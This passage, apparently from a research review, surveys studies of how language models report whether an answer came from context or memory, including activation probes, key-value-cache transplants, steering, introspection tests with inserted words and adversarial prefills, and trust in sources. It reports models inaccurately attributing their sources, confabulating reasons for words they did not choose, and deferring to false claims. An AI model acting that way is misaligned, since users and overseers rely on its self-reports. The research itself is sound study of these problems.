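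They picked a name from a passage and used three kinds of prompt to check whether the model could produce it without the passage. If any prompt worked, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If none did, they left the name in place, so the model had to read it, and removed a different name to keep the passages similar. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called". This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

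Their main probe blends activations from all $L$ layers before classifying them:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell h_\ell.$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$ along with the rest of the probe, and most of the weight went to the middle and upper-middle layers. The results use macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the two classes. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer, compared with about 0.84 for a probe that used only the final layer. It scored 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the passage's text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording alone predicts the answer only to a limited extent.

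The probe was also right 92% to almost 100% of the time on two outside collections of questions, but a probe that only detected whether a question came with a passage would have scored perfectly. Every question in one collection came with a passage containing the answer, and none in the other did.

Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions that a model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as recalled, so it detects more than the presence of a passage. When unrelated passages happened to contain the answer, the probe's score fell to 0.724. The score of a small neural network used in place of the linear classifier fell to 0.541, close to guessing. The linear probe seems to detect something about how the model got the answer, but part of its success comes from detecting that the answer appears somewhere in the context.

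In a further test, the model could answer from memory and was also given the right passage. The probe classified 87% of these answers as read from the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models rely on the context over memory when both are available. The test does show that the probe detects more than whether the model can recall the fact. But nobody knew which source the model had used, and a probe that is partly sensitive to the answer's presence in the context would give the same result.

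Even a perfect version of this probe would reveal only an answer's provenance, not its evidential status.

### Documents the model may have seen in training

The hardest case for provenance is a retrieved document that was also in the training text, because the model could produce the same answer by reading or by recalling. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, tried to find a trace of this overlap by running a model with and without the document. For each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the activations without the document, $h_\ell^0$, from those with it, $h_\ell^c$, and measured the change along one direction:

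$$\text{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^c - h_\ell^0, v_\ell \rangle.$$

The researchers used 100 passages to estimate $v_\ell$, the direction along which these changes vary most. This leaves one number per layer. A classifier then used the numbers from 10 to 23 layers, along with some simpler measures that added almost nothing, to predict whether the document was a "member" of the training data.

They tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 250 Wikipedia passages from the WikiMIA benchmark. The AUC, the chance that a passage in the training data scores higher than one outside it, ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Baselines that measured how predictable each passage was to the model had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60.

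These figures may be a poor measure of training exposure. According to the paper, the members came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the non-members from after February 2018. Articles from different periods mention different events and people, so a classifier could learn to tell old text from new. The labels are also doubtful, because developers released all nine models in 2024 and could easily have trained them on Wikipedia pages from 2018 onwards. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels indicate likely, not verified, exposure.

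Other researchers had already shown that this kind of benchmark is unreliable. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on only the words in each passage. They tested it on six datasets, including WikiMIA, whose members and non-members were collected after a model's release. The language of the two groups differed strongly in all six, and the classifier often beat methods that used a language model. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences of this kind in most of the newer benchmarks it examined.

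Yu and colleagues' controls do not remove the problem. When they matched members with non-members on similar topics, the AUC changed by at most 0.06, but the matched passages still came from different periods. Their likelihood baselines measure how predictable a passage is, not which words it contains. They also report AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on a second benchmark, BookMIA, which consists of book excerpts. Its non-members come from books first published in 2023 or later, and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.914 on it for a classifier that uses only the words.

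On a third benchmark, MIMIR, the signal disappeared, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's members and non-members coming from different collections of text, but such a difference should make the two groups easier to separate. Meeus and colleagues say MIMIR began as a random split, although removing duplicates later may have introduced some difference. If they are right, the method failed on the only benchmark of the three where the age of the text could not help it. Alternatively, these newer models may have been trained on both groups, leaving no difference in membership to detect.

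The exact scores also deserve little weight. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.778 in the main results but 0.957 in later comparisons on the same benchmark. A variant of the method uses the membership labels of 100 passages to choose its directions, and those passages are also among the 250 it is scored on, which could inflate its AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98.

Even if the method detected training exposure, it would not show where an answer came from, since a model can read a document that it has also memorised. Yu and colleagues say that it does not certify which source any individual answer used. Brink and colleagues' study has the stronger design because they controlled which source was available, but it covers only short factual answers. Neither study has a known correct label for cases where reading and recalling would give the same answer.

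### Readable information may go unused

A probe can read a property from a model's activations without showing that the model uses it, as Marks and Tegmark's experiments demonstrate. They added a truth direction to a model's activations while it processed false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

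Conversely, the difference-of-means direction for likely text scored 0.70, even though probes for likely text were poor classifiers of truth overall. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this result, but they noted that truth and likelihood nearly coincide for these Spanish statements.

The provenance studies offer less evidence about whether models use the information that probes detect. Brink and colleagues found that errors were more common when the probe's output did not match the source the model needed, but they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. Yu and colleagues added random noise to groups of layers and call the results causal evidence, but they measured the noise's effect on their classifier, not on the model's answers. Noise in the first few layers reduced the classifier's performance nearly to chance, as one would expect if every later layer depends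 on them.

A model's internal state could therefore contain a clear trace of having read an answer even when its output attributes the answer to memory. To find out whether the trace affects the model's output about its sources, researchers have to change the internal state, for example by transplanting cached activations from one run into another, and then ask again.

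## Interventions on how a model reports its source

Probes show only that an internal property and a label tend to occur together. To test whether the property causally affects the model's report of its source, researchers change the property, keep everything else the same, and see whether the report changes. They also make random edits of the same size to check that merely disturbing the model does not have the same effect.

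In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) made such edits after a model answered a question but before asking it where the answer came from.

### The key-value cache and three hypotheses

For every token, each layer of a model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the layer processes a new token, it also computes a query $q$, compares it with the key $k_s$ of each token so far, and takes a weighted average of the values $v_s$:

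$$\sum_s w_s v_s, \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_r e^{q \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The key-value cache stores the keys and values so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. The word "France" in a question can have different cached values depending on which document came before it. By editing the cache, researchers can change the results of the model's earlier processing without changing any words in the conversation.

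Suppose a model reads a document, answers that the capital of France is Paris, and then has to name its source. Afendulev and colleagues considered three ways it could do this:

- It rereads the document and checks whether the answer is there.
- It judges whether the answer agrees with its parametric knowledge.
- It uses a trace that the process of answering left in the cache.

The researchers wrote one-sentence documents for 155 facts, such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols. All the documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so they could copy cache entries between runs without shifting their positions. They told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted their knowledge, and the models had to report their source as either "context" or "knowledge".

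| Document | Expected answer | Expected source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers tested two OLMo models and two Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified, except when OLMo-3-7B read an irrelevant fact. In that case, 81–82% qualified, and the rest were excluded mostly because the model refused to answer.

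### Changing the document or the cache

In the first experiment, a model read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant fact, and all four models still reported "context" as the source every time. In the reverse case, a model read about Ottawa and answered "Paris". When the researchers replaced that document with one that said Paris, the models still reported "knowledge" every time. The models could quote the replacement documents, so they had access to the new text, and rereading the document therefore cannot explain their reports.

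Next, the researchers left the document alone and changed the cached keys and values for the question and answer. They paired two runs in which a model answered "Paris", one with the supporting document and one with the sentence about snow, and copied these keys and values from the first run into the second. The second run's only document was still the sentence about snow, but the model now reported "context". Copying in the opposite direction made the model report "knowledge". In all four models, every eligible report changed to match the run that the copied keys and values came from. Copying between runs with the same kind of document changed no reports.

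The answer was "Paris" throughout, so the change cannot be explained by the answer's agreement with parametric knowledge. Models could also attribute a false answer to their own knowledge. When the researchers transplanted only the question's cache from a run about snow into a run that had answered "Tokyo", Qwen3-8B reported "knowledge" every time, although in 97.2% of these cases it could still read "Tokyo" in the document. Qwen3-32B reported "knowledge" only 25.8% of the time.

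In three of the four models, when both runs gave the same answer, transplanting only the question's cache changed 75–100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's cache changed 0–3%. This does not show that the trace forms before the model looks up the answer, because the researchers counted the formatting tokens before the answer as part of the question, and a model predicts the first word of its answer from the last of those tokens.

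### Steering the report

Afendulev and colleagues then looked for a simpler description of the trace in the two smaller models. At each layer, they averaged the values over the question's tokens and, separately, over the answer's. They found the mean difference between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents, and added it to the cache or subtracted it:

$$d = \text{mean}\left(\bar{V}_{\text{supporting}} - \bar{V}_{\text{irrelevant}}\right), \qquad V' = V \pm \alpha d.$$

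The steering directions were fitted on some kinds of fact and tested on others. At a strength of $\alpha = 3$, steering flipped 98.9–100% of reports across the four kinds of document, while random directions of the same size flipped at most 1.1%. In the two main conditions, the models could still repeat their answers and quote their documents afterwards.

However, a strength of 3 adds three times the average difference between the two kinds of run. At a strength of 1, steering flipped 0% to 42.6% of reports, depending on the model and document. Adding an average difference can control the report, but it only roughly reproduces the natural trace.

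A more precise edit worked without amplification. Let $u$ be a fitted direction of length 1, $v_R$ a value in the run that receives the edit and $v_D$ the corresponding value in the donor run. The edit replaces only the part of $v_R$ that lies along $u$:

$$v' = v_R - \langle v_R,u\rangle u + \langle v_D,u\rangle u.$$

For example, if $u = (1,0)$, $v_R = (1,3)$ and $v_D = (5,2)$, the result is $(5,3)$. Replacing these parts of the values, and the corresponding parts of the keys, flipped 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. Transplanting everything except these parts flipped only 1.1% in OLMo and 0% in Qwen. As a control, the researchers held back other parts of the cache that differed about as much between runs, and the transplant flipped 100% of reports in OLMo and 94.7% in Qwen. The fitted directions therefore account for almost all of the transplant's effect in these models.

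Applying the same value directions while the models answered also changed their answers. In these tests, the document gave a false answer and the instructions opposed the steering. When the researchers told the models to use the document, steering towards memory switched the answer to the remembered one in 71% of OLMo's runs and 51% of Qwen's. When they warned the models that the document might be wrong, steering towards the document switched the answer to the document's in 85% of OLMo's runs and 73% of Qwen's. Random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except in the test of steering OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24%.

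### Available or used

These experiments do not distinguish between a document being available and the model using it. When a document gives Paris as the capital of France and the model answers "Paris", the model may have read the answer or recalled it, but the expected report is "context" either way. A trace that encoded only "this document is about France" could explain the transplants and the effect of steering on reports. Such a trace could also make a model more likely to take its answer from the document.

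Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving a model the same false document twice, once with instructions to follow it and once with a warning about errors. They fitted a direction to the difference between the runs and corrected for the effect of the instructions alone. Subtracting this direction from the answer's values removed 77–100% of "context" reports in Qwen and 31–72% in OLMo. But the model gave different answers in the two runs, so the direction may partly encode the answers themselves.

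The results also do not show how often source reports are correct, because the researchers excluded runs with unexpected reports. The main tests used short, templated facts and one wording of the source question.

A test on Wikipedia paragraphs, adapted from the DynamicQA benchmark, gave similar results. When the researchers removed or replaced a false paragraph after the answer, 98.4–100% of reports stayed "context". Transplanting the question-and-answer cache made 97.2–100% of reports match the donor run. This test still used only questions that the models could answer from memory and did not include steering.

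### Recognising inserted words

Another experiment tested whether a model can detect that it did not choose a word in its own reply. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically called it an accident.

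Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activations representing bread while the model processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to call the word intentional, and in the published examples it invented a reason for having thought of the word. A pattern for an unrelated word had a smaller effect, and adding the bread pattern only after the reply had no similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, though many other Claude models showed some.

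This suggests that the models use their earlier internal state to judge whether they chose a word, but it does not show that they consult a stored intention. The added pattern also changes how the model represents the sentence, so a model that inferred the word again from the sentence would also rate "bread" as more likely.

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a similar test by editing the cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For example, they asked the model to think of a food, started its reply with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone else had written those words. In each of five subject areas, the model gave a probability of at least 0.56 that someone else had. They then replaced the cached request with the cache from a request to describe haggis. With such edits, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The edit worked even when they made it after the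 reply was complete.

But this edit replaced the cached request with a different one, so a model that only checked whether the reply fitted the request would give the same verdicts. Afendulev and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the words of the question and answer identical.

Without such edits, models do not reliably recognise inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that detection by frontier models was only partial and depended largely on writing style. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the replies that someone else had started.

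### Replications and criticisms

Most follow-up work concerns a related test, in which a model has to detect that someone has added a concept to its activations. In Lindsey's study, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. Results on open models vary widely. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, although it tested only two concepts on a compressed version of the model. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% with a prompt that included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found no reliable reports of internal changes in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters.

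A model may also detect that something is unusual without detecting an internal change. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed a model towards a concept, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with the concept. Models that could detect internal edits often mistook these prompts for edits. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that adding concepts to 14 open models tended to make their yes-or-no answers less certain, even on whether the Earth is flat. General disturbance explains Lindsey's inserted-word result less well, because the pattern for the inserted word had more effect than patterns for unrelated words.

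Lindsey's inserted-word test and the cache transplants have different strengths. Lindsey knew that the model had not chosen the word, so if the model said it had meant to write the word, it was wrong. Afendulev and colleagues knew which document was available, but often not which source the model had used. But their transplants used answers the models had produced themselves and internal states from ordinary runs, whereas Lindsey inserted the word and added an artificial state.

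Both designs show that a report depends on an earlier internal state, but neither shows that the model has a separate ability to inspect that state. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a threshold. The rule's output would depend causally on the activations without any self-monitoring. For someone who wants to know where an answer came from, this distinction matters less than the report's accuracy.

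### Labels for training source reports

Developers could use interventions to train models to report the source of a belief more accurately. Training on correct examples alone may not be enough. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers replaced the activation with another value, the reports often failed to reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other cues.

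Tang and colleagues then replaced activations during training as well, and trained the model to report the new values. They minimised

$$L = wL_{\text{normal}} + (1-w)L_{\text{replaced}} + \beta L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first two terms penalise errors in reporting normal and replaced activations, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The last term penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions. This training made the reports follow the replaced values much more closely and improved reports of normal activations on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill transferred to new token positions, but not to neurons or layers absent from training.

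Developers could copy the cache from one run into another with the same question and answer, then train the model to give the report that is correct for the first run. The visible document would no longer reveal the correct report, so the model could not succeed by rereading it.

Without such controls, a model may learn a shortcut. Singh and colleagues examined another study's labels, which recorded how strongly a model's internal state favoured its own knowledge or a contradicting claim in the context. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted these labels with 50–57% accuracy. The models themselves scored 42–54%.

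The donor run also needs a correct label. "Knowledge" is a safe label if the document is about snow, but "context" is uncertain if the document says Paris and the model already knew the answer. Developers could add runs with the Tokyo document and vary the instructions so that the model answers "Tokyo" in some and "Paris" in others. The answer would then identify the source, and a trace of which document was available would not be enough to predict the label. But a model could still learn to report whether the original document contained its answer rather than whether it used the document.

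Developers would also need to test the trained model on different wordings of the source question. Nguyen and colleagues found that training models to recognise inserted text as unintended did not help the models answer a question about whether someone had tampered with the reply.

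## Prompted tests of source memory and trust in sources

In a prompted test, researchers set up a conversation in which they know where each piece of information came from, then score the model's replies. Unlike cache editing, this doesn't require the model's weights, so it works on closed models as well as open ones. However, it shows only what a model does, not which internal state causes it. Some tests measure whether a model can tell its own words from words in the prompt. Others measure whether it gives a claim more weight when the evidence or the source is better.

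### Own words and supplied words

Ranjan and colleagues adapted their word-pair task from one that psychologists had given to people. In half of the trials, the prompt contained both words of a pair (say, "bed" and "sleep"), and the model had to copy the second. In the other half, the prompt contained only the first word, and the model had to generate a second. The model then stated whether the second word was external or internal, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

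When the question came straight after the word pair, all six models correctly identified all their own words. This takes little memory, because the prompt showing whether the pair was complete is still close by. The models also leaned towards answering "internal", meaning that they had produced the word themselves. When the steps came in separate messages, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 correctly attributed only 47.9% of the supplied words and claimed about half of them as its own. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 attributed all of them correctly.

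Some mistakes began before the source question, when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one. If it then labeled that word as its own, the answer was arguably correct. Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word in 63.2% of the trials with supplied words when everything was in one message.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Much of this gap reflects a habit of answering "external" rather than a better memory for supplied words, since the models also gave that answer for 62% of their own words.

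Signal detection theory separates the habit from the ability to tell the words apart. Let $H$ be the share of its own words that a model calls its own, and $F$ the share of supplied words that it calls its own. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means that the model cannot tell the two kinds of word apart. A $d'$ of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct on both kinds, if the model favours neither answer. The averages above give about 0.4. Ranjan and colleagues calculated $d'$ separately for each run and found that most models were close to 0 without feedback. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with 2.0 after 10 word pairs and 1.6 after 20. One version of Gemma 3 27B called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs.

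In half of the runs, each new item began with feedback on whether the model had got the previous one right. This feedback removed the habit of answering "external", and average accuracy was about 57% for both kinds of word. Overall accuracy hardly changed, averaging 57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it. Effects varied widely between models. In the runs with 10 word pairs, $d'$ rose to 2.3 in Llama 3.3 but fell to −0.95 in Gemma 3 12B. The negative value means that Gemma could partly tell the words apart but tended to attach the wrong label. Feedback also multiplied the odds of miscopying a supplied word by 3.7.

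In the immediate test, the models were more confident when they were right, but after the delay their confidence was no longer a guide to accuracy. On the six-point scale, delayed confidence was 0.06 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback. In Llama 3.3, with feedback and 10 word pairs, the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was only 0.34, because the model's confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, feedback made Llama's confidence a better guide to accuracy.

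All six models are open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, and none is a frontier model. The delay also differs from a delay for a person, because the earlier words normally stay in the context, where a model can look them up. The lookup is not trivial, because a supplied word appears in both the user's message and the model's own reply. But Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at the default set by the software that ran the models. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the software could have dropped the earliest pairs, and no model could then have answered questions about them.

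### How a claim's wording affects belief

A model that recognises a claim as someone else's still has to decide how much to believe it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, measured how much the phrasing matters. They took 3,462 facts, such as the capital of France, and wrote a false version of each in 19 ways. After each false claim, they asked the model whether the capital was London and, separately, whether it was Paris. A model followed the prompt if it accepted London and rejected Paris, and followed its memory if it did the reverse. They used only facts that the model got right without the false claim, and calculated

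$$\text{context-following rate} = \frac{\text{prompt}}{\text{prompt} + \text{memory}}.$$

The analysis covered 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Phrases about evidence had some of the desired effects. Claims that began "According to the World Factbook" ranked as significantly more persuasive than chance would predict, while those that began "My brother believes" or used "might" ranked as significantly less persuasive. Plain hearsay ("I've heard that") did not differ significantly from chance.

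However, the persuasive phrasings also included commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and baby talk such as "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London". These add no evidence but take the claim for granted, which may be why they work.

Following the prompt is sometimes the right response. Claims that began with "Suppose" also ranked as persuasive, and someone who has agreed to suppose that London is the capital of France might reasonably answer accordingly. All the claims were false and contradicted facts that the models knew, so the experiment cannot show whether models trust authorities more when they should. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models were less easily persuaded.

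### Experiments, eyewitnesses and lucky guesses

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, came closer to comparing tested claims with untested ones. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o science questions and passages that contained the correct answer. One version of a passage attributed the answer to a precise, controlled experiment, and another attributed it to a witness's observation without an experiment. Other pairs contrasted a reputable source with an anonymous one, recent findings with older ones, and detailed evidence with general remarks.

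In Bayesian terms, evidence $E$ supports a hypothesis $H$ if $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$, and stronger evidence should raise the probability further. The models' stated confidence was significantly higher with the stronger passages (p = 0.015), as was a measure of how often repeated answers agreed (p = 0.038). The probabilities the models assigned to their answers showed no consistent effect.

When the models had to state their confidence, passages about experiments and recent findings raised both their confidence and their accuracy. Reputable sources and detailed evidence also raised confidence, but the models answered more accurately with the weaker versions. A language model wrote the passages, so the two versions may also have differed in ways unrelated to the strength of the evidence. The results still suggest that these fairly old models responded to descriptions of how someone had established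 a claim.

Kim and colleagues also wrote passages in which a guess or a vague memory led to the correct answer. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on science questions.

| Passage | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.85 |
| Lucky guess | 85% | 0.84 |
| Proper explanation | 84% | 0.94 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that models handle lucky guesses badly. The model's stated confidence supports a milder reading, because it rose after an explanation but not after a guess. But the model still adopted the guessed answer about as readily as the explained one, so the weakness of the support seems to be reflected in its stated confidence but not in its answer. The other two measures of confidence tended to rise after a guess, so they do not support the milder reading.

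On school mathematics problems, wrong evidence that contradicted the correct working lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 8% to 2% but raised its stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.93.

### Turkish suffixes and trustworthy reports

Turkish has two past-tense suffixes. *-DI* (as in *gördü*) is traditionally for witnessed events, and *-mIş* (as in *görmüş*) is for reports and inferences. Karakaş and Şimşek tested whether models choose between them as people do. Every test sentence reported second-hand news and left the verb blank. One began "According to the municipality's text message, the water…" and another "According to the lady next door, the water…". The study therefore varied how trustworthy a report was, not whether the speaker had witnessed the event.

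Seventy-five native speakers filled in the blanks. Of the answers that used one of the two suffixes, *-DI* made up 67.7% when the source was trustworthy and 51.8% when it was not.

The researchers then gave 200 such sentences to ten models, several of them tuned on Turkish text. When the models could write any word, many answers used neither suffix, and one model produced no usable answers. Like people, Gemma 3 27B used *-DI* more often for trustworthy sources (98.5% of its usable answers) than for the others (88.9%). Another model, Orbita, used it less often for trustworthy sources (67.5%) than for the others (81.5%). When the prompt asked for the past tense, only Gemma 3 27B showed a significant effect. When the models had to choose between two complete words, no difference remained significant after correction for the number of models.

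Karakaş and Şimşek's description of a clear gap between people and models is fair for most of the ten models, but the forced-choice results are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The difference between trustworthy and untrustworthy sources was 16.0 percentage points for a Turkish version of Gemma 2 and 12.6 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 15.9 for people. The models were tested on only 100 sentences of each kind, which is too few to detect an effect of this size reliably after the correction.

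The researchers also point out that most models scored only 50–58% when *-DI* counted as correct for trustworthy sources and *-mIş* for the others. By the same rule, the Turkish speakers would have scored about 58%.

The human pattern is also not an ideal for a system that should report what its claims rest on. A speaker who uses *-DI* for a trusted text message is reporting second-hand news in the form that traditionally marks witnessed events.

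### Trust in real news sites

A more direct test of trust measures how far a model changes its answer after being told what a source claims. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the teacher-to-pupil ratio in a given country and year. They recorded the model's first answer, $P_1$, told it that a named news site gave the answer as $C$, and recorded its new answer, $P_2$. $C$ was the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.

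The 132 news sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers took from a combination of several organisations' ratings. They paired sites with claims at random, so a reliable site was no more likely to have the right number. They defined source discernment as

$$\rho(\Delta, R), \qquad \Delta = |P_1 - P_2|,$$

where $R$ is the site's reliability and $\rho$ is a rank correlation. A value of 1 would mean that more reliable sites always produced larger changes, and 0 that reliability made no difference. In a survey of US chatbot users, 96% of the 144 people who saw the final wording agreed that a chatbot should update more for reliable sources.

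The average correlation across models was about 0.03, and no model scored above 0.06. The correlation with the site's popularity was about twice that average, at 0.07, but still very low. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o scored 0.06 and GPT-5 scored 0.032, although GPT-5 was better at keeping correct answers and at moving towards accurate claims. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so the result does not cover the frontier models of late 2026.

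Differences in units between questions make low scores more likely, because an answer in billions can change by much more than a percentage, but they cannot explain the result. When the researchers compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same multiple of the true answer, the more reliable site produced the larger change in only 51–52% of pairs, counting each tie as half.

The study also has a rule that a model should keep its first answer if it is correct, whatever the source. The first answer was correct in about 37% of trials, and a model that followed the rule perfectly would show no source discernment on those questions. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, so the source could make less difference to its results, which could hide some improvement in newer models.

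### Rating a source and discounting it

Models could show low source discernment because they cannot distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones, or because they can but do not use that distinction when they update. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to update more for reliable sites.

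| Comparison, when models rated the site first | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's rating and the site's measured reliability | 0.41 |
| Size of the update and the model's own rating | 0.46 |
| Size of the update and the site's measured reliability | 0.089 |

The models therefore rated the sites' reliability moderately well, but their updates barely reflected those ratings. If the updates had matched the ratings exactly, the last figure would have been about 0.41. Raising it from there to 1 would require more accurate ratings.

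A simple formula, which Ashkinaze and colleagues use in a simulation, shows what discounting would look like:

$$P_2 = P_1 + \alpha(C - P_1).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight that the model gives to the claim. Suppose a model estimates that a solder melts at 190 °C and is then given a claim of 180 °C. If it rates a metals laboratory at 0.9 and an anonymous forum at 0.2, and uses these ratings as weights, its estimate should move to 181 °C for the laboratory and 188 °C for the forum. A model that gives the same ratings but moves to 184 °C in both cases rates the forum lower but gives both claims the same weight.

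The 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their knowledge of the sites, because they rated each site after reading its claim. An absurd number could lead a model both to rate the site low and to keep its first answer, regardless of the site's reputation. A cleaner test would collect the ratings in a separate conversation.

Asking for a rating improved source discernment, which was about 0.03 without it. Telling models to think step by step instead improved two measures related to the claim's accuracy. More reasoning may therefore not be enough unless something directs the model to the source. Describing the task as Bayesian updating also improved source discernment, but it made models abandon correct answers more often.

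Shao and colleagues found that the strongest models could combine reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated how reliable the reports were, so the arithmetic of weighing evidence is probably not the main obstacle for these models. With a real website, the model has to recall the site's reputation from its weights, turn it into a number and apply that number, all unprompted.

### The hearsay objection

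In these trials, the model has only a user's claim about what the news site answered, and the user could be mistaken or lying. A model might reasonably distrust all such claims, and its source discernment would then be low even if it could judge sources well.

Distrust of the user explains smaller updates better than it explains equal ones. Suppose a user passes on a yes-or-no claim accurately half of the time and otherwise makes up an answer by tossing a coin. A source that is right 90% of the time then becomes a report that is right

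$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$$

of the time, while a 60% source becomes a 55% report. The better source still deserves more weight. The objection works fully only if the model ignores the user altogether, or suspects that people who invent claims prefer to attribute them to reputable sites. The models did not ignore the user, since they changed their answers in about half of all trials.

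Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested the objection on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, with 2,000 trials for each combination of model and wording. In one new prompt, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. In another, they presented the claim as a search result.

| Wording | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| A user reports the claim | 0.029 | 0.023 |
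| The model has "verified" the claim's source | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| The claim appears as a search result | 0.034 | 0.002 |

Neither wording changed source discernment significantly. The margins of error are about ±0.044, so a small improvement is possible but a large one is not. This is good evidence against the objection for these two models, but both are small models within their families. The new wordings were also only statements in a prompt, and the model had not searched for anything. A stronger check would let the model call the search tool itself, as one experiment in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does with a lookup tool.

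### Sources that the prompt describes

That study also seems to contradict the news-site result. Its experiments kept a question and a false answer fixed and varied who endorsed the answer. More credible sources had more influence, and an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed models far more often than the user's own belief did. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises work by Bajaj and Tiganj, who likewise found that models defer more readily to an earlier answer when it is labelled "human expert".

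The studies are compatible if models respond to credibility described in the prompt but make little use of what they know about a particular named source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a source, and reputed credibility, which comes from third-party judgments. An "authoritative reference" has presumed credibility. All 132 sources in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues were news sites, so the models could not tell them apart by type and had to know each site's reputation.

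How much models trust one type of source over another also depends on the subject. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, meaningless but profound-sounding statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. In earlier research, people had rated the scientist 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale. The models gave the spiritual leader equal or higher ratings. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models rated the scientist higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. The study used only two statements of each kind, so the size of the effect could easily differ with other statements.

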